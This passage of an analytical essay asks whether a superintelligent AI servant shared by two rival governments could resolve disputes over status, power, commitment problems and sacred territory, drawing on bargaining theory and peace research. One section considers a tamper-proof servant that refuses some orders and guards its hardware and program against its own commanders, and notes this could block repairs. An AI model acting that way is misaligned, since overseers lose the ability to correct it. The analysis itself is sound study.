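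The servant could instead create an audience that ranks below the commanders. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) models a seller of status goods whose customers care only about rank. A buyer's status is the fraction of people with lower-level goods, plus half the fraction with goods of the same level. People who buy nothing have zero status, but they raise every buyer's status by ranking below the buyers. If everybody buys, average status is 0.5. If only a fifth of people buy, the buyers' average is 0.9, because the other four fifths rank below them.

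A servant could raise the standing of both A and B by surrounding them with admirers, either people or machines. With a billion admirers ranked below them, A and B would be first and second out of a billion and two instead of out of two, but B would still be behind A. This helps a principal that wants to stand high in the world, but not one that wants to stand above the other. Admiration may also be worth little to a person who asked the servant to produce it.

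Since people seem to care so much about looking richer, the servant might try to make each principal look ahead. This could fool outsiders for a while, if each principal's public saw different figures. It wouldn't satisfy the principals, because either could order the servant to say who was really ahead, and A can't enjoy being seen as the winner by B unless B believes A is winning.

### Changing preferences and living with inequality

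Preferences about rank might change. Some participants in Bottan and colleagues' study already wanted others to be richer, so humans can evidently live without wishing to be ahead. A servant could offer a principal therapy, arguments or some more direct way to care less about rank. It would need the principal's consent, just as it would need consumers' consent to re-engineer their tastes to prefer plants.

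A principal that judges the offer by its present aims has a reason to refuse. If B alone stops caring about rank, A can take the lead without resistance, which B now wants to prevent. A joint change is more attractive. If both have been spending heavily to stay level and both stop caring at once, neither falls behind and both save the money. Each would still need proof that the other had really changed, and a principal that expected to win would have little reason to join.

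Drexler replies that the gap doesn't need to close if everyone becomes rich enough, as in his example of starships and orbital spacecraft. This reply works well when people want rank for what it buys. Someone who wants a high income so that their children can attend a good school may stop caring about income rank once every school is excellent.

Growth works less well for anything in fixed supply. Hirsch noticed that when many people want such a good, a market in effect auctions it, and relative wealth decides who wins. If A has nine times B's wealth, A can outbid B for a painting, and still can after both become a thousand times richer. If B objects to A being ahead, a higher standard of living doesn't address the objection. Whether B accepts the gap then depends on *b*. In the model, B would accept a hundredfold gain alongside a thousandfold gain for A if *b* is 1, but not if it is 3.

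### Ending the race without changing the ranking

Even when rank is zero-sum, the total effort people put into competing for it can vary. Tyssedal reports that Hirsch considered such competition wasteful, because people put in more and more effort to reach the same positions. Nye disagrees in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality* and sees the competition as spreading the benefits of growth more widely. But it isn't obvious that two governments racing to build the taller dam would spread those benefits. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, gives a small-scale example of the waste. When university students chose between more income and shorter working hours, the share choosing income rose from 36 to 47 per cent if the choice affected their income relative to others.

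A shared servant could prevent some of this waste. Suppose A's dam is 200 metres high and B's is 190. If both order the servant to keep building, they might end up with dams of 1,000 and 950 metres and several flooded valleys, with A still ahead. If both agree to stop at the present heights, they keep the same ranking without the extra building and flooding, which is a Pareto improvement over the race. Because the servant does all the building, it could also ensure that neither side secretly adds height, as long as neither can order it to ignore violations.

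B may refuse to stop now because that would leave it in second place for good. A could compensate B, perhaps with electricity, which A could easily spare after a large enough expansion. Or the servant could raise B's dam to 200 metres and then stop, though A would have to give up its lead. Both principals would accept equal heights if each only refuses to be behind. If either insists on being ahead, the servant can make the race slower or have it use fewer resources, but it can't give both of them the taller dam.

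## Power over others and control of the servant

A government that insists on having the taller dam may care less about its height than about being able to cut off water to the country downstream. The servant can give both A and B more power to do things, such as lighting towns or curing diseases, and neither has to lose for the other to gain. But power over another party comes at that party's expense. If A can shut off B's water whenever it likes, B's supply isn't secure, and the servant can secure it only by taking that power away from A.

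A and B could each have power over the other, for example if A controls the river and B controls the port that A's ships use. This might make both of them behave better, but only one of them can make the final decision on any single matter.

As with power over others, one principal's share of control over the servant can grow only if the other's shrinks. Suppose A and B give it conflicting orders 100 times in a year. If it follows A 70 times, it can follow B at most 30 times. If it acts only when both agree, it carries out none of these orders, and neither gets more control. Critch's weights, *w* and 1 − *w*, also add up to one however capable the servant is, although greater capability makes each share of control more valuable.

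How much of this conflict a servant can remove depends on why the principals want power. A might want control of the river only so that B can never ruin A's harvest, and may give up that control if the servant makes the harvest safe some other way. But if A wants B's obedience for its own sake, nothing else the servant could offer would replace it.

### The bargaining range

When power is a means to something else, fighting for it is usually wasteful. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments that know war is costly don't settle beforehand and avoid the cost. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than a fight.

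In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are what A and B would each lose by fighting, whoever wins, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. It exists whenever both sides would suffer such losses, neither side likes to gamble, and they can divide the stake finely enough. Fearon thinks side payments usually make such a division possible.

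The costs in these formulas are fractions of the stake. If the stake grows a thousandfold and a fight does no more damage than before, each cost falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the range narrows to between 0.5999 and 0.6001. A deal still exists, but A and B could miss it by misjudging A's chances very slightly. Command of a superintelligence would be a stake of this kind. But if a fight would wreck the servant, the damage grows along with the stake and the range stays wide.

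These figures assume linear utility, and diminishing returns make the range much wider. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), two great powers hold 10 units of resources each, and one of them will soon dominate. Without a deal, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each side values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000. Both sides prefer the equal split as long as each has between about an 8 and 92 per cent chance of winning. There is usually plenty of room for a deal, so it is unclear why governments fail to reach one.

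### Private information

One reason two sides may fail to agree on how to divide a stake is that each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B thinks its own chance is 0.6. If A then insists on at least 0.7 of the stake and B on at least 0.5, their demands add up to 1.2 times the stake, so no division can satisfy both.

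Fearon argues that such a disagreement can't explain a war by itself, because the two sides could compare their evidence and settle on one estimate. But each gains by misleading the other, which stops them. If B could make A demand less by saying it was ready to fight, B would say so whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and mostly discounted the warnings.

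The 1904 war between Japan and Russia shows why a side that is stronger than its enemy expects may not reveal its strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once, partly because Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces. Russia had repeatedly refused Japan's offers of compromise, so Japan could have gained by persuading Russia that the odds were this close. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it.

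A trusted servant could solve both of Japan's problems. Each principal could open its files to the servant, which would report only that A's chance of winning was 0.6. Neither side would have to believe the other or show it any plans. A principal could refuse the inspection, but if strong principals generally accept, refusing suggests weakness.

The servant could also correct honest mistakes. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances because the other side refused to back down. He suggests that limited reasoning may therefore cause more disagreements about relative strength than military secrets do. A superintelligence should be especially useful for correcting poor reasoning.

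Willingness to fight is harder to inspect than weapons. B's leaders may not know how many deaths they would accept to keep the gorge, and the servant might have to study them more intrusively than they would allow to predict it. Still, the optimists' case looks strong here, because the obstacle is a lack of reliable information, much of which the servant can supply.

### Shifts in power

Even when both sides know everything, a deal can fail because one side could not be held to it later, which is called a commitment problem. Fearon shows this by extending his model over time. Suppose the river is worth 1 each year, and each principal values next year's river at 0.9 of this year's, so owning it forever is worth 10 today. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the river for good. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.9 from next year onwards. Each year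 A proposes a division, and B can only accept it or fight.

From next year, fighting would bring B an expected 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0, so A will be able to demand the whole river. The most A can give B for keeping the peace is therefore all of this year's river, worth 1. If B attacks now, it expects 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks this year | 5 | 3 |
| B accepts all of this year's river, and A takes everything afterwards | 9 | 1 |
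| A keeps 60 per cent every year | 6 | 4 |

Both principals prefer the permanent division in the last row to a war. A would promise it today, but next year A would have no reason to keep the promise, so B attacks. As Fearon puts it, a declining state like B fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not a later attack. He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, because they expected Russia to keep growing stronger and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans.

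The speed of the shift matters. Suppose A's chance of winning instead rises from 0.6 to 0.67, 0.75, 0.84 and finally 0.9 over four years. A can keep the peace by giving B more than 90 per cent of the river in each of the first three years and 60 per cent in the fourth. B ends up no worse off than if it had fought, and A ends up better off. War becomes a risk when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side cannot compensate the declining one out of what they have to divide in the meantime. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell finds this pattern behind several kinds of war.

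The thing A and B are bargaining over can also cause the shift. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Likewise, B might give up the gorge for a fair price if A could not then use the dam to dictate the price of everything else.

Superintelligence could bring a larger and faster shift than any of these. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States had superintelligence and nobody else had anything close. Sharing one servant prevents such a gap only while the sharing lasts. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. A short period of sole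 command might therefore become permanent, which makes taking turns a dangerous way to share a servant.

A principal might also seize command by surprise. Suppose that whoever moves first gains sole command with probability 0.95, and that each side still loses 0.1 of the stake in a fight. A and B must then each receive at least 0.85 of the stake to have no reason to strike. Those shares add up to 1.7 times the stake, so no division can satisfy both, even though both would prefer half each to a fight. The usual remedy of punishing cheats in later rounds doesn't help, since a principal that has lost command may never get the chance to punish.

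Fearon doubts that such an extreme first-strike advantage has caused many wars. Leaders in 1914 thought striking first was very valuable, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He expects first-strike advantages mostly to narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to war and to make other problems worse. But a servant that obeyed whoever held the right password could change hands much faster than an army can mobilise and win a war.

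### Secure defence

If principals want power mainly to be safe, the servant could make them safe directly by building the secure defences that Drexler thinks possible. In Fearon's model, strong defence widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A would win with probability 0.4 if it attacked and 0.8 if B attacked, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, as before. Any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.9 would then keep the peace.

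Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) proposes that rivals deploy defensive systems together, in a way each can verify. Verification matters because a missile shield also makes it safer for its owner to fire missiles. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler expects advanced AI to handle the technical work and sees the main difficulty as moving from competition to cooperation despite institutional inertia and expectations formed over thousands of years of conflict.

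When two principals share a servant, each needs defences against the other. If the servant runs these defences, a principal that gains sole command of it can switch off the other's. If each principal runs its own, those defences would have to withstand a superintelligence controlled by the other principal. That would require a second system almost as capable as the servant, and the principals would then be close to having a servant each.

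Secure defence can also protect someone who breaks a deal. Forethought's 2026 essay points out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union both stayed vulnerable, which made cheating less attractive. If B can no longer hurt A, it can't punish A for taking more than its agreed share of the servant's output.

Very strong defence would also make the initial division of resources more important. *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned to overcome them, but that the defender's advantage might last indefinitely between star systems. If so, whoever held a star system when defence gained this advantage could keep it. This would give A and B more reason to fight over star systems before then, though less reason afterwards.

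### Contracts that the servant enforces

The servant could address the commitment problem more directly by enforcing the deal. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, letting parties trade without trusting each other. In the river example, B attacks only because A can't bind itself to the 60–40 division. If the servant would enforce that division whatever A said next year, B could safely accept it.

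*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how two countries might have an AI enforce a treaty between them. They would train the AI to understand the treaty and aim to enforce it, and they would give it the means to do so, perhaps by making every military and police robot in both countries obey the treaty. They would store copies of the AI in several places so that nobody could destroy it, and they would occasionally load the original version to check that the working copies still had the same goal. Each country would also have to verify that the other had no robots outside the system, and Forethought thinks this would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside an AI.

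The servant could enforce most deals between A and B well. For example, it could deliver the agreed water, measure both dams and withhold electricity from whichever side cheated, and neither A nor B could stop it alone.

But a contract about command of the servant is harder to enforce. Courts can enforce contracts partly because the parties don't control the court. Here the parties are fighting over the enforcer itself. If the servant obeys whoever commands it, a principal that gains sole command can order it to ignore the contract. The contract could then prevent other breaches, but not the one B fears most, which is the other principal taking sole command. Forethought's 2026 essay notes this danger in its own proposal for a jointly built army that AI would control. An enforcer strong enough to be credible has always been worth capturing, which is one reason no world police force exists.

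Forethought replies that capture might matter less for an AI enforcer, because the parties would design its motivations together and could make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. Both principals can inspect a jointly built servant from the start. If each side instead built its own system to bind itself, neither could easily tell what the other's system was really programmed to do. But one side might secretly build another AI that the treaty doesn't cover. Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether a deal on this scale could hold, though more hopeful than not.

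### A servant that refuses

A tamper-proof servant will refuse some orders. Suppose A and B initially order it, jointly, never to accept either of them as its sole commander. If A later orders it to obey only A, it will refuse.

One can still call this obedience, because the servant takes its orders from A and B as a pair, and neither can cancel a joint order alone. A bank does something similar when it won't release money from a joint account on one signature. The servant needs no aims of its own to behave this way, since it is following the earlier order.

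However, a bank clerk only has to count signatures, while the servant would have to decide which orders amount to a bid for command, and most large projects shift power a little. A new power plant in A's territory makes A's industry stronger, and better schools in B's territory might produce better generals. A could take command in small steps if the servant refused only open attempts, but a servant that refused everything that might upset the balance would in effect be governing both countries.

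The servant would also need to be able to resist its commanders. If A could switch it off and start a fresh copy without the rule, the rule would have little effect. So the servant would have to guard its hardware and program against A, which is a lot of independence for a servant. People who worry about AI safety would worry about this ability to prevent tampering, because the servant could also use it to prevent repairs.

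The principals would have to choose who may change the rule, and each choice has a cost.

| Who may change the rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whoever commands the servant at the time | A principal that seizes command cancels the rule |
| A and B together | A threatens or bribes B's leaders, or replaces them with its own people; a mistake that favours A lasts until A agrees to correct it |
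| Nobody | Any mistake lasts for good, even if both want to correct it |

Joint consent seems the best of the three options. It keeps the servant correctable without letting either principal take over alone. But the servant must judge whether B's consent is genuine and, after a coup or a disputed election, who counts as B. B's government and its opposition might disagree about this, and neither could settle it by giving an order, because the order would have authority only if that side already counted as B.

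A superintelligence can probably solve the commitment problem, but only if the principals give up some of their authority over it. Principals who want power as a means to other ends may find this worthwhile, because neither can then use the servant against the other.

### Principals who want to rule

A principal that wants power for its own sake gains little from the same bargain. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic", although wealth can soften rivalry over status.

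| What A wants | What B wants | Can the servant satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independence | Yes |
| To rule B | Independence | No |
| To rule B | To rule A | No |
| To rule B | Good government, whoever provides it | Yes, if A governs well |

Suppose A and B each want to rule the other. Each then needs its own decision to stand whenever they disagree, which is impossible for both. They could divide authority by topic, so that A decides B's foreign policy and B decides A's farming, but this satisfies them only if each is content with part of what it wanted. They could also rule in alternate years. But if the servant will remove a ruler on a fixed date, that ruler doesn't have final authority, and if the servant won't, the other side may never get its turn.

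The servant could offer A substitutes for B's submission. *Persistent Path-Dependence* predicts that future rulers will be able to design new beings that sincerely support them, so the servant could in principle supply A with a nation of willing subjects. But like the admirers it might create for a principal that wants status, these subjects wouldn't satisfy A if A wants B in particular to submit. A simulated B that obeyed A would fail for the same reason if A knew it was a simulation.

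Even so, A and B don't have to go to war. Fearon's range depends on what each side expects from fighting, whatever its reasons for wanting to win. If B's defences leave A with a one in ten chance of conquering B, and a failed attempt would do A serious harm, A will probably settle for trade. The servant can therefore keep the peace even though it can't satisfy A. But A gets almost nothing of what it most wanted, so neither the strong nor the weak form of the optimists' claim holds.

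How often this matters depends on how many people want to rule others, and the evidence on that is poor. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* says that people like having power and want more of it for its own sake, but doesn't measure this. *Persistent Path-Dependence* cites a long record of rulers crushing their rivals, including Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938, which killed about a million people. It adds that leaders have recently entrenched themselves in Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus. It also says that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

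This record shows that rulers often cling to power but doesn't explain why. The same essay offers another explanation, that staying in power helps rulers protect whatever else they value. A ruler who expected prison or death after leaving office would cling to power even without enjoying it.

Some historians think fear explains more wars than ambition. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began "as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". If Taylor was right, secure defence and enforceable contracts might have prevented many of those wars. But governments that want to conquer a neighbour also like to call their wars preventive, so the judgement depends on how well historians can distinguish leaders' real motives from their stated ones.

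Rulers have rarely been safe enough for anyone to rule out fear as their motive for seeking control over others. A shared servant could provide better evidence of motive by guaranteeing A's borders, water and electricity, and then seeing whether A still wanted control over B.

Even a rare wish to rule others could cause trouble in a large group. Suppose each government has an independent 5 per cent chance of wanting to rule the others. The chance that none of the governments sharing a servant has this wish is then about 90 per cent for two governments and about 8 per cent for fifty.

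## Territory and things that cannot be divided

A government that demands a piece of land may only want something the land provides, such as water, oil or distance from an enemy. The servant can often supply those things another way. But if two governments each want the whole of one particular place, the servant can't make a second one.

### Land wanted for what it provides

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in the 1967 war. Any line across the desert would have left Egypt without part of its territory and Israel with Egyptian tanks closer than it wanted. But Egypt mainly wanted sovereignty over Sinai, while Israel mainly wanted to be safe from an attack across it. The Camp David accords of 1978 and the peace treaty of 1979 produced what Follett would have called integration. Israel returned the land by 1982, and Egypt accepted limits on its forces there. In the strip nearest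 Israel, Egypt could station only civilian police, alongside international observers.

Israel also had airfields and oil wells in Sinai. The United States helped build two replacement air bases in the Negev desert, and promised to supply Israel with oil if it couldn't buy enough elsewhere.

*Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* assumes that states can settle such a dispute only if their promises not to attack are credible, and notes that borders are usually fortified even after a peaceful settlement. The demilitarised desert made Egypt's promise easier to believe, because Israel would see an army crossing it well before it arrived. A superintelligent servant that watched both armies could give the same warning without the desert. It could also replace lost wells with desalinated water and lost oil with other energy. Where people want land only for security, water or energy, the strong form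 of the optimists' claim looks right.

Even when the parties have to share the land itself, a simple rule may be enough. *Dividing the Indivisible* (Young 1994) describes how the Law of the Sea negotiations dealt with mining on the ocean floor. A company that applies to mine must develop two sites, and an enterprise acting for developing countries chooses one of them, so the company has a reason to make the two equally good. The rule works because nobody minds which patch of seabed they get.

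People do care about other places. The Israeli government that gave up Sinai refused to give up the West Bank, which it regarded as part of the historic Land of Israel. Egypt spent years trying to recover Taba, about a square kilometre of coast that Israel kept after 1982, and got it back in 1989 after arbitration. The beach hotel there is very unlikely to have been Egypt's main reason for wanting it.

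### Whether anything is truly indivisible

Political scientists disagree about whether such attachments can make a place impossible to divide. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could in principle lead to war, because an issue with only a few possible outcomes might have none that both sides prefer to fighting. But he finds this less convincing than his explanations based on private information and commitment problems. Governments usually disagree about several things at once, so one can take the land while the other takes money or gets its way on something else. They could also take turns or draw lots. His examples of indivisible issues, which he doesn't find wholly convincing, are abortion and which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. When an international issue is indivisible in practice, he thinks the cause is something like domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

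Powell argues that the real obstacle is a commitment problem. Suppose the gorge is worth 1 to whoever holds all of it and nothing to anyone who holds only part. As in the earlier bargaining-range example, A expects 0.5 from a fight and B expects 0.3. A lottery that gives A the gorge with probability 0.6, its chance of winning a fight, is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it to fighting. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a fight is still worth 0.3 to it. If A loses, it has the same reason to fight. Neither can trust the other to accept the result, so the lottery fails.

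If Powell is right, a servant could solve the problem by holding a lottery for the gorge and defending the winner's claim to it, as long as the loser can't take over the servant. People might still refuse to take part. Young says that countries and families rarely use lotteries, because losers envy the winner and regret having entered. India and Pakistan tossed a coin for some of their common property at partition in 1947, but probably neither would have done so for a holy city.

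The political scientists Monica Toft and Ron Hassner think that some places are indivisible to the people who claim them. According to the anthropologist Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Toft describes a homeland as an indivisible part of a group's identity. She accepts that people create this indivisibility, but she sees no reason to expect it to behave differently from natural indivisibility unless someone can show that such beliefs are easy to change. On this view, Fearon's side payments may fail because the claimants won't accept any payment for the place.

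Hassner adds in *The Path to Intractability* that disputes over land tend to harden with time. The claimants increasingly see the territory as a single whole, its boundaries become clearer, and substitutes become harder to find. Once this has happened, negotiators can't split the territory, shrink it or swap it for something else.

### The Temple Mount

The walled platform in Jerusalem's Old City that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif fits this description unusually well. In *What Is Sacred Space*, a chapter first published in 2009, Hassner uses two properties, centrality and vulnerability, to judge how likely believers are to fight over a site. Centrality depends on how strongly they believe that the site lets them communicate with the divine, contains a divine presence and gives meaning to their faith. Vulnerability depends on how strictly they control entry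 and visitors' behaviour, because stricter rules give outsiders more ways to cause offence.

Jews and Muslims revere the same rock at the centre of the Temple Mount, so a line across the platform would deprive at least one of them of the part of the site it values most. Jews pray towards the Mount and identify the rock with the foundation stone of the world and the site of their ancient Temple. Only the high priest could enter the Temple's innermost room, and only on one day a year. Muslims believe that Muhammad ascended to heaven from the rock. According to one Muslim tradition, a prayer in Jerusalem is worth a thousand prayers and a prayer in Mecca a hundred thousand, but Mecca's higher rank doesn't make Jerusalem replaceable.

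Hassner's other examples show why both properties matter. Four religions revere Mount Kailash in Tibet, but hardly anyone visits its 22,000-foot peak, so believers have little occasion to clash there. St Peter's in Rome is central to Catholicism, but tourists of all faiths can enter most of it.

After capturing the Temple Mount in 1967, Israel left an Islamic trust in charge of running it, under rules that let Jews visit but not pray. The compromise has lasted for decades without satisfying everyone. Breger (2021) describes how Hamas began firing missiles at Israel after seeing pictures of Israeli troops entering the compound, though it had other reasons to start a conflict.

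Sosis thinks few disputed territories are like this. He distinguishes sacred spaces, such as temples and cemeteries, from sacred land, such as the city of Jerusalem or the whole Land of Israel. People build walls around sacred spaces and enforce strict rules inside them, but they live ordinary lives on sacred land and are often vague about where it ends. Residents of Tzfat, in northern Israel, told Sosis that the holy people buried there and in nearby Meron protected both towns from terrorism. In August 2002, a suicide bomber killed nine people on a bus at the Meron junction. The residents kept their belief and told Sosis the junction was outside Meron's historical borders.

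He concludes that negotiators can divide the physical land if they leave the idea of it intact. A servant might therefore settle most of a dispute over a country and still face deadlock over a few hundred metres of it.

### Paying people to give up something sacred

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond to side payments for things they hold sacred. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. Absolutists, who rejected a compromise however much it would benefit their people, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and over 80 per cent of the refugees.

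Each participant responded to a basic two-state deal, the same deal with a material benefit, or the same deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group saw two sets of deals, one of which was as follows:

| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and admits no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
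| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees may settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of the fear of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

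The material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. They cut by three quarters the odds that a settler would express intense support for violence. They roughly halved the odds that students would express intense anger and disgust, and that refugees would say they would feel joy at a suicide attack. The concessions changed nothing practical. For example, the settlers' basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel. The concessions also didn't make people more confident that the deal would succeed.

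The deals were hypothetical, so Ginges and colleagues measured what people said rather than how they acted. The money was also modest, since a billion dollars a year was about $140 for each Israeli at the time. A small offer might offend people whom an enormous one would persuade. But the promise of a life free of war also backfired, and that is one of the most valuable things a superintelligent servant could offer.

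Later studies by the same researchers found similar results elsewhere. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran describes research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians as well as Israelis and Palestinians. Material offers could backfire even over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no religious significance.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) cites a study in which benefits such as monetary compensation increased support for a peace agreement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots. This is compatible with the earlier result, because money could win over enough ordinary opponents to raise average support while making absolutists angrier. A payment might therefore help a deal pass a referendum but also give its most violent opponents another reason to attack it.

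In spring 2022, Cavatorta and colleagues also asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank peace deals made from eight possible changes to the status quo. Of the 256 combinations, 55 were better than the status quo for both publics on average. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, a largely symbolic concession. Palestinians also valued unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone, and Israelis didn't seem to mind it.

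These results suggest that a servant could find deals that most people on both sides would welcome. But the deal with the largest joint gains left the settlements, the capitals and military control as they were, so it improved daily life mostly by avoiding the territorial questions. A quarter of the Israelis preferred the status quo to every deal they saw. The survey also predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed.

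### What a superintelligent servant could offer

Suppose B regards the gorge as sacred and A claims it too. The servant's options for helping either of them depend on why they want it.

| Offer | Wants what the gorge produces | Wants to worship there | Wants to own it | Wants the other side kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New land | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| An exact copy | Satisfied | Rarely satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
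| Use by turns | Partly satisfied | Often satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Layered sovereignty | Satisfied | Often satisfied | Sometimes satisfied | Not satisfied |
| An apology | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Perhaps more willing to bargain | Perhaps more willing to bargain |

Religions have long made copies of their shrines. Hassner describes local synagogues, churches, mosques and Sikh gurdwaras as mirror sites, which echo a central shrine in their design and rituals. They let people worship close to home, but their prayers and rituals constantly recall the original, so they don't replace it. A more exact copy wouldn't replace it either if worshippers value the original for what happened there.

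A copy could be more useful in a dispute over a movable relic. If both principals agreed, the servant could make a perfect copy, shuffle the two and erase every record of which was which. Each side would take one, with an even chance of holding the original. Neither would ever know it had lost, so neither would be in the position that, in Powell's argument, tempts a loser to fight. Many believers would find the idea appalling, though, and it can't work for a gorge, because the copy would be in a different place.

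Taking turns has partly worked in Hebron, at the tomb that Jews call the Cave of the Patriarchs and Muslims call the Ibrahimi Mosque. In 1994 a Jewish settler killed 29 Muslim worshippers there. Israel then divided the building between the two religions and gave each the use of all of it on ten days a year. Soldiers guard the site, and neither side regards the arrangement as just. A servant could run such a timetable with far less friction. But Breger reports that some religious people think a place loses its sacredness if the other side sets foot on it. If both claimants believe this, their orders are logically incompatible.

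Layered sovereignty divides the rights to a place instead of the place itself. Young suggests Jerusalem could become a largely autonomous city-state, governed by a council of representatives from its religious and ethnic groups, with guaranteed access to the holy sites. In December 2000, President Clinton proposed Palestinian sovereignty over the Haram and Israeli sovereignty over the Western Wall below it. One version of the proposal would have required both sides to consent to any digging beneath the platform or behind the Wall. Human officials would struggle to manage hundreds of such rights, down to who may repair each stone, but a superintelligence could do it easily.

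The greater obstacle is that many people on both sides, as Breger notes, think they have nothing unless they control a place absolutely. At the Camp David talks earlier in 2000, the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat demanded full sovereignty in East Jerusalem. He said of accepting less, "A billion Muslims will never forgive me."

An apology uses no resources, but a servant can't make one on A's behalf. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that, if Israel apologised for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. A former Israeli general told them that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Each side wanted a statement from the other and may have feared speaking first and getting nothing back. A servant that both trusted could hold the two statements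 and publish them together. Some leaders would still refuse. *What Sustains Wars* quotes the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad saying in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of Israel.

### Whether leaders can undo indivisibility

Optimists can reply that leaders helped make these places indivisible and can make them divisible again. Sosis quotes the political scientist Stacie Goddard, who calls indivisibility "a construction", and he gives examples of governments setting aside supposedly absolute claims. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel transferred Gaza's governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the settlers in 2005. Saudi Arabia barred Jews on the ground that they would defile the sacred land, but during the first Gulf War it reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers, who wore identity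 tags reading "Protestant B".

Religious authorities can make such changes easier. *War on Sacred Grounds* (2025), the updated edition of Hassner's book, analyses successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. In Jerusalem, leading rabbis forbade Jews to enter the Temple Mount in case they stepped on its holiest ground, which made it easier for the government to leave Muslims in charge. In Mecca, militants had seized the Grand Mosque, where Islamic law forbids fighting. Senior clerics ruled that Saudi troops could use force to retake it. The rabbis and clerics interpreted religious rules without asking believers to abandon them.

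These cases show that leaders can sometimes loosen a claim, but each of these leaders had a reason to. A leader who has told the public for years that a place is eternal and indivisible may lose office by dividing it. Cavatorta and colleagues recount that Ehud Barak, then Israel's prime minister, backed away from a deal with Syria over the Golan Heights because he thought his public wasn't ready. A servant could help a leader in this position by drafting terms and finding out what the public would accept. But if A's leader uses the gorge to stay in power, A won't order the servant to weaken the public's attachment to it. If B gave that order, the servant would be working against A, one of its own principals.

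Disputes also become harder to settle the longer they last and the more people they hurt. Cavatorta and colleagues found that Israelis who had suffered violence in the conflict, or knew a victim, would accept fewer than a third as many deals as other Israelis. A shared servant would therefore do best to settle territorial questions before anyone has fought over the land or become attached to it. Mars is a good candidate because nobody has ancestral ties to it. A and B would probably find it easier to agree on a boundary there before either of them lands, since Sosis cites evidence that both children and adults tend to treat whoever first possesses a thing as its owner.

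## Values that reach into other people's lives

A boundary on Mars would settle where A and B may build, but B might still object to what A builds on A's side. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this a meddling preference, a preference about what others do with what is theirs.

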